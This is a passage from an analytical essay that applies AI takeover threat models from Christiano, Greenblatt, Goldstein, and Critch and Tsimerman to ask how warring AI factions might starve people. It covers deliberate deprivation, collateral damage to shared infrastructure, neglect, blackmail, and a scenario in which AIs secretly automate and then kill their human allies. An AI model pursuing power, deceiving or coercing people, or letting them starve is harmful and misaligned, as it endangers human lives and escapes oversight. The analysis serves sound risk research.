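But he thought conflict could change this. A delay of a few days barely sets back AI systems as a whole, but it can set one of them back a great deal if a rival does not wait. Suppose two factions each double their industrial capacity every 30 days, and one of them pauses for 10 days to protect farmland. From then on its rival has 26 percent more capacity, which might be enough to win a war. Christiano thought this kind of pressure to grow fast or take resources from people was the most likely reason for humanity to die after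 a takeover.

Soares did not expect long fights over resources. He suspected the disagreement was over how hard it would be for a single AI system to gain a decisive advantage. If one system could do so quickly, rival factions would not last long enough for hunger to affect the outcome.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, covers similar ground. By a takeover he means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He describes three ways this could kill people on a huge scale:

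- Killing people might help the AI systems to win power or keep it.
- Their industrial expansion might make the Earth uninhabitable.
- They might actively want people dead, which he thinks is unlikely.

If a takeover happened, Greenblatt would expect about half of all people to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Like Christiano, he thinks a little concern for people would usually be enough to keep them alive. One exception he gives is an industrial race among several AI systems that cannot coordinate, if sparing people would use up a substantial share of any one system's resources.

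In a 2026 response, John Clark Levin argued that probably either few people would die or almost no one would survive. People who saw industry making their planet uninhabitable would fight back, so the machines would have to defeat them or lose. Hospitals, power grids and armies can also hold deaths down for a long time and then fail together. Levin put the chance that an advanced AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of humanity at 8 percent.

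Levin's point about sudden failure fits Broadberry and Harrison's account of blockaded countries, which cope until they have nothing left to give up. His expectation of all-or-nothing outcomes fits hunger less well. Even the highest estimate of civilian deaths in wartime Germany is little more than 1 percent of the population, while about 60 percent of the Soviet soldiers captured in the second half of 1941 died within months. Whether hunger kills someone depends on their access to food, which varies widely even within one city. A war between AI factions that caused famine could easily kill a tenth or a third of the people affected.

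### Three ways people could go hungry

People could starve in a war between AI factions for quite different reasons.

| Form | What the faction wants | Who loses food | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deprivation | Lower output from its rival, or a concession | The rival's workers and their families | Allied blockade of Germany |
| By-product of attacks on shared systems | Damage to the rival's machines | Anyone who relies on the same electricity or transport | Iraq's water supply after the bombing of 1991 |
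| Neglect | Nothing from the people concerned | People the faction no longer needs | Soviet prisoners of war in 1941 |

The difference matters most for how the hunger might end. A faction that starves its rival's workers to win a concession can stop once it gets one, but a faction that has simply stopped feeding people wants nothing from them, so they have no concession to trade for food.

Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments mostly concern neglect and the seizure of resources. In their scenarios, people die because machines take the land or energy, or because people are in the way. The Hunger Plan also aimed to take resources, so it is a closer parallel than the naval blockades.

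### What deliberate deprivation could achieve

A rough formula shows how much output a faction would lose if hunger reduced its workforce:

output lost = labour's weight in output × fall in labour × share not replaced

Labour's weight is the percentage by which output falls when human work falls by 1 percent. The fall in labour includes work lost because people die, flee or become too weak to work normally. The share not replaced is the part of the missing work that neither machines nor other people take over.

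| Invented example | Labour's weight | Fall in labour | Share not replaced | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction that depends on workers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Faction after extensive automation | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3% |

The same hunger does almost fifty times as much damage to the dependent faction. Most of the difference comes from labour's weight, which is twelve times higher, and the rest from how hard the workers are to replace. A 14 percent loss would be serious in a close war, though German steel production had fallen further by October 1918, for other reasons.

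The formula works only for moderate losses. If every worker in the dependent faction disappeared and nobody replaced them, it would give a loss of only 60 percent. Cotra argues, much more realistically, that removing all the people from any major sector today would stop its output.

The formula fails even for the automated faction if people do a single indispensable task. Suppose people do only 5 percent of the work, but that includes repairs without which the other 95 percent would eventually stop. If all the repairers left and nobody could replace them, the formula would give a loss of at most 5 percent, but the true loss would approach 100 percent. If hunger instead cut repairs by 30 percent and machines made up four-fifths of the shortfall, 6 percent of the repairs would go undone. Output could then fall by as much as 6 percent, twenty times the formula's estimate.

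This is why the middle stage of dependence, when machines do most jobs but people still do a few essential ones, is hard to assess. The faction's vulnerability to hunger would depend on those few jobs, and nobody might have tested how important they are. Average figures for labour would make the faction look almost immune.

### Why a small workforce is hard to starve

Even if those few workers are essential, a hostile faction could find it very hard to make them go hungry. Their own faction would feed them first, and the fewer workers it depends on, the less food it needs to keep operating.

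Suppose everyone in a population eats the same amount, an attack removes 30 percent of the food, and the targeted faction can distribute the rest as it likes. If essential workers and their families make up 60 percent of the population, the faction can still feed all of them normally. Everyone else is left with a quarter of their former food, and many of them will die, but the faction's essential labour need not fall at all. To reduce that labour, the attacker would have to remove more than 40 percent of the food, or more than 99 percent if essential workers and their families were only 1 percent of the population.

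Stored grain makes the attack even harder. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support a large AI population. German planners in 1941 assumed that a Soviet citizen consumed 250 kilograms of grain a year. At that rate, 5,000 people would need 1,250 tons a year. Britain needed about 15,000 tons a day in 1917, which would feed those 5,000 people for about twelve years if they could keep it from spoiling.

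If Lee is right that the number is in the millions, storage is a bigger task. Ten million people would need 2.5 million tons of grain a year. A faction that expected a war could still store much of this in advance, but its workers would probably live in ordinary towns, with relatives and neighbours who also needed food.

Protection would still be imperfect, as it was in past wars. But based on the arithmetic, automation seems to make deliberate starvation less damaging to a faction and harder to carry out. Everyone outside the protected group would still be exposed to hunger.

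### What happens if both sides do it

A faction would also have to consider retaliation. Its output relative to its rival's is what counts in a war, so it gains nothing if both sides lose equally. The next table starts with two equal factions and applies the losses from the formula, 14 percent for a dependent faction and 0.3 percent for an automated one.

| If each side starves the other's workers | Attacker's loss | Rival's loss | Attacker's output relative to its rival's |
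|---|---|---|---|
| Both depend on workers | 14% | 14% | Unchanged |
| Only the rival depends on workers | 0.3% | 14% | Up 16% |
| Only the attacker depends on workers | 14% | 0.3% | Down 14% |
| Neither depends on workers | 0.3% | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Deliberate starvation is most tempting to a faction that has automated sooner than its rival, because it can expect to lose little if the rival responds in kind. If both factions still depended on people, each would suffer about as much harm as it inflicted, and if both had automated, starvation would achieve almost nothing.

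Such an advantage would also end once the rival no longer needed human workers, so a faction planning for an eventual war might prefer to fight before then. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a side that expects its opponent to become stronger has a reason to attack first, and that the opponent may anticipate this and strike even earlier. He thinks sudden changes in power are especially dangerous because they leave little time to find allies or negotiate. If machines could take over the last human jobs within months, as Cotra's view allows, the rival would quickly become less vulnerable to hunger.

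Goldstein, a philosopher, wrote about war between AI systems and humanity. His argument also applies fairly well to war between two AI factions, because it depends on the balance of power between the sides and very little on whether they are human or AI.

### Whether hunger would be too slow

The most obvious objection to hunger as a weapon is that it works slowly. A machine without electricity stops immediately, while a person without enough food can often keep working for weeks or months. The German army did not ask for an armistice until the fifth year of the First World War. Christiano imagines AI systems for which a few days' head start matters, and Goldstein expects them to make some decisions far faster than people can. A faction fighting at that pace would have little reason to wait for hunger to weaken its enemy.

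AI factions would also depend directly on supplies other than food. In past wars, shortages of fuel and industrial materials usually reduced an enemy's ability to fight more than hunger did, and the difference would be even greater for a faction made up mostly of machines.

Speed would matter less if neither side could win quickly, which could happen if both protected their data centres well or avoided destroying hardware they hoped to capture. A war of attrition might follow, and food blockades have been used in such wars. A faction that valued machines much more than people might prefer hunger because it leaves the machines intact. But a rival that kept its machines and had stored food for its essential workers could go on fighting, so this reason for using hunger applies mainly against a rival that needs a great many people.

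An AI faction might also use hunger as a threat, rather than to reduce output. Christiano thought relatively weak AI systems might threaten people, and carry out the threats, to make them back down. A rival could threaten a faction that cared about its people in the same way, but this would have no effect on a faction that was indifferent to them and did not need their work. Unfortunately, the faction that treated people best would then be the easiest to blackmail. Saddam's indifference protected his government in a similar way.

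Past blockades give reason to doubt that such threats would often succeed. But most of the blockaded governments fed their supporters while other people went short of food. A faction that put great weight on everyone's welfare might respond differently, and its rival might know this.

### Why a deal would usually be better

Goldstein uses the *bargaining model of war*, in which two sides divide a fixed quantity of resources either by agreement or by fighting. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so there should be a division that both sides prefer to war.

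In one of his examples, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. If there are 100 units to divide, the winner gets 80, so each side can expect 40 from fighting. Any agreement that gives each of them more than 40 is better for both.

Starvation could make agreement more attractive. If the winner needs workers and many of them die, the war destroys more of what the factions are fighting over. If the total loss rises from 20 to 30 percent, for example, each side can expect only 35 units from war, and both will accept a wider range of deals. This works only if the factions place some value on the people who would die.

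Bargaining can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose two sides are contesting 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner. If each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 48 units from fighting, so they can still agree on an even split. If each thinks its chance is 70 percent, each expects 56 units, and they can't agree because satisfying both would take 112.

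Hunger could cause this kind of disagreement. In the middle stage, neither faction might know how much output its rival would lose without a few thousand workers, and the rival would have reasons to claim it could manage without them even if it couldn't. Goldstein gives many reasons why people would find AI capabilities hard to measure, including that AI systems tend to behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Two AI factions might understand each other better than people understand either of them, especially if they had similar designs. But even a faction itself would be unsure how much it depended on people until it had tried to do without them.

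A deal also works only if both sides will keep it. If one faction agrees to peace today and automates next year, it may then be able to demand better terms. The other faction can foresee this, so it may refuse an agreement that would otherwise suit both. A promise not to automate could solve this, but the two sides would need a way to check that it was being kept.

A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* says a large fraction of social scientists, perhaps most, think war is usually more wasteful than trade between well-informed parties who can negotiate. Wars happen anyway, partly because the parties are often poorly informed or unable to negotiate. Trade is also a weak guarantee of peace. Britain was the largest buyer of German exports before 1914, but the two countries tried to ruin each other's economies during the four years of war that followed.

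Automation might weaken that guarantee too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots let countries mine, farm and manufacture for themselves. The countries trade less, come to see one another as expendable, and prepare for war. The scenario is fictional and meant to show what is possible. It fits the retaliation table, in which a faction loses its reason for restraint once it no longer relies on anything the other side can take away.

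### Missing limits on harming civilians

AI factions that went to war might still agree not to starve people. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that enemies limit wars by settling on obvious boundaries, which Schelling called *focal points*, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These boundaries usually hold only if both sides have something similar to lose, so that each can punish a violation by committing the same one.

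Goldstein worries that AI systems fighting humanity would have no equivalent of civilians. Any AI system might be able to join the fighting, and people could offer AI systems no equivalent protection in return for the safety of human civilians. A rule against destroying farmland might fail for the same reason, since AI systems may have no farms or territory like a human country's.

He illustrates the problem with a simple game. Each side chooses between limited and total war, with these results:

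| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| You fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that shows restraint alone gets nothing. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a side believes the other is more than 50 percent likely to show it too. A familiar rule can give each side that confidence, but AI factions might not have one.

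Two AI factions that both depended on human workers could make an obvious bargain not to starve each other's people. Their shared vulnerability might make a war between them safer for people than a war between machines and humanity. But this would not be enough by itself to secure a bargain. In the First World War, Britain and Germany each tried to cut off the other's food, and an American proposal that both relent came to nothing.

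The rule would also collapse once one side automated. That side would lose little from retaliation, so total war might be its best choice whatever the other side did. Goldstein suggests several ways to create symmetry between AI systems and people, such as clearly separating civilian AI systems from military ones. A separate agreement between two AI factions to protect everyone's food might last longer if people or states outside the conflict still had the power to enforce it.

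### People on both sides

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that future conflicts are not especially likely to set all AI systems against all people. AI systems would probably have different aims, as human groups do, and people would be divided among the sides. He also thinks wars come mainly from the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace. Groups with very different values can live together under a working legal system.

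If he is right, a war between AI factions might look more like past wars. Each side would include people with votes, weapons or useful skills, and some of its leaders might be human. Those people could object to going hungry themselves or to starving civilians on the other side, particularly if they had relatives there. A faction whose human allies lived among its rival's workers could not easily cut off the workers' food without harming its allies, unless the two sides held separate territories.

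But human allies could also make starvation more useful. Blockades have relied on neutral governments, customs officers, sailors and traders, and human supporters could give an AI faction the same help. People have also been willing to starve other people during long wars, so having humans in charge on both sides is not much of a safeguard.

In an exchange with Barnett, one question was whether people would act together to control the supply of human labour or ally with different AI groups. A united workforce could refuse to work for any faction that starved civilians, which would be a powerful threat while AI systems still needed many people. But existing conflicts between countries make such unity unlikely, and workers with hungry families may find it hard to refuse a faction that offers food.

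People who chose a side might be safe only as long as that side needed them. Greenblatt notes that AI systems might kill fewer people in order to keep human allies during a transitional period. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a minority of humanity accepts two AI systems as its government, and the AI systems and their supporters win the global war that follows. The AI systems give the survivors pleasant lives while secretly building an economy that can run without people. Once that economy is ready, they kill the survivors.

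The story assumes that the supporters gain no lasting protection from having helped, which is possible but far from certain. They could ask for control over weapons or power supplies instead of promises, and an AI faction with several human allies might worry that betraying one would lead the others to distrust it.

### Hunger as a by-product

A faction could cause a famine without meaning to starve anyone. People and AI systems use the same electricity and many of the same roads, ports and communications. Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside human cities, so an attack on AI systems could kill large numbers of civilians. Even an attack that spared the residents might disrupt the services that bring them food.

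Iraq's water system failed after its power supply was bombed in 1991, which is an example of such indirect harm. Electricity would be an even more important military target in a war between AI factions, because the enemy AIs themselves would need it to run.

A faction that no longer needed the people affected would also have less reason to repair the damage it caused. A faction that still depended on them would want the food system working again soon, at least for its own workers. Shared supply chains therefore restrain attacks only while both sides rely on them to feed people they need. They do not protect people who share a power grid with machines that could get power elsewhere.

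Automated weapons could make this kind of hunger more likely. In another scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, governments program fleets of drones to respond to border violations. Each response triggers a larger one, and the machines keep fighting as people die. People could go hungry in such a war without anyone choosing starvation as a strategy, because those who might have negotiated a pause for food would have lost control of the fighting.

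Widespread hunger would still be far from human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in different places and circumstances and can often adapt. An argument for extinction has to explain why the survivors could not recover. A famine caused by damaged infrastructure would probably be worst in big cities and less severe where people grew their own food, as hunger was in wartime Germany.

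### Neglect by a faction that needs nobody

Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story in which starvation is the main cause of death and no one intends it. Robots take over nearly all work and become most of the world's consumers. It becomes more profitable in more and more places to cover farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines than to grow food. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and most of those who remain starve within a few years.

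Peace between AI factions would not prevent this outcome. Two factions might strike a bargain that spares them both the damage of fighting but makes no provision for people. The bargain could even lead them to neglect people sooner if each used the peace to finish automating.

Whether a faction would let people starve depends heavily on how much it cared about them and how many resources feeding them would take. Soares thinks that getting an AI system to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general. Christiano thinks minds usually have complicated preferences, so a little concern for the civilization that created them is quite plausible. Greenblatt leans towards Christiano's view and estimates about an 85 percent chance that AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. None of these views rests on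 much evidence about systems as powerful as the ones they describe.

The share of a faction's output needed to feed people would fall if its economy grew faster than its human population. Suppose feeding them takes 5 percent of output at first, and output then doubles every year while the population stays the same. After ten years, feeding them would take about 0.005 percent. Christiano's and Greenblatt's tiny fractions apply to a later and much richer economy. A young faction fighting for its survival would have to give up a share much closer to 5 percent, and a slight concern for people might not be enough to make it do so.

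People would therefore be in most danger of neglect soon after a faction stopped needing their labour, while it was still relatively poor and had a dangerous rival. Feeding them would still take up enough of its land, energy and transport that it would want to use those resources for the war instead.
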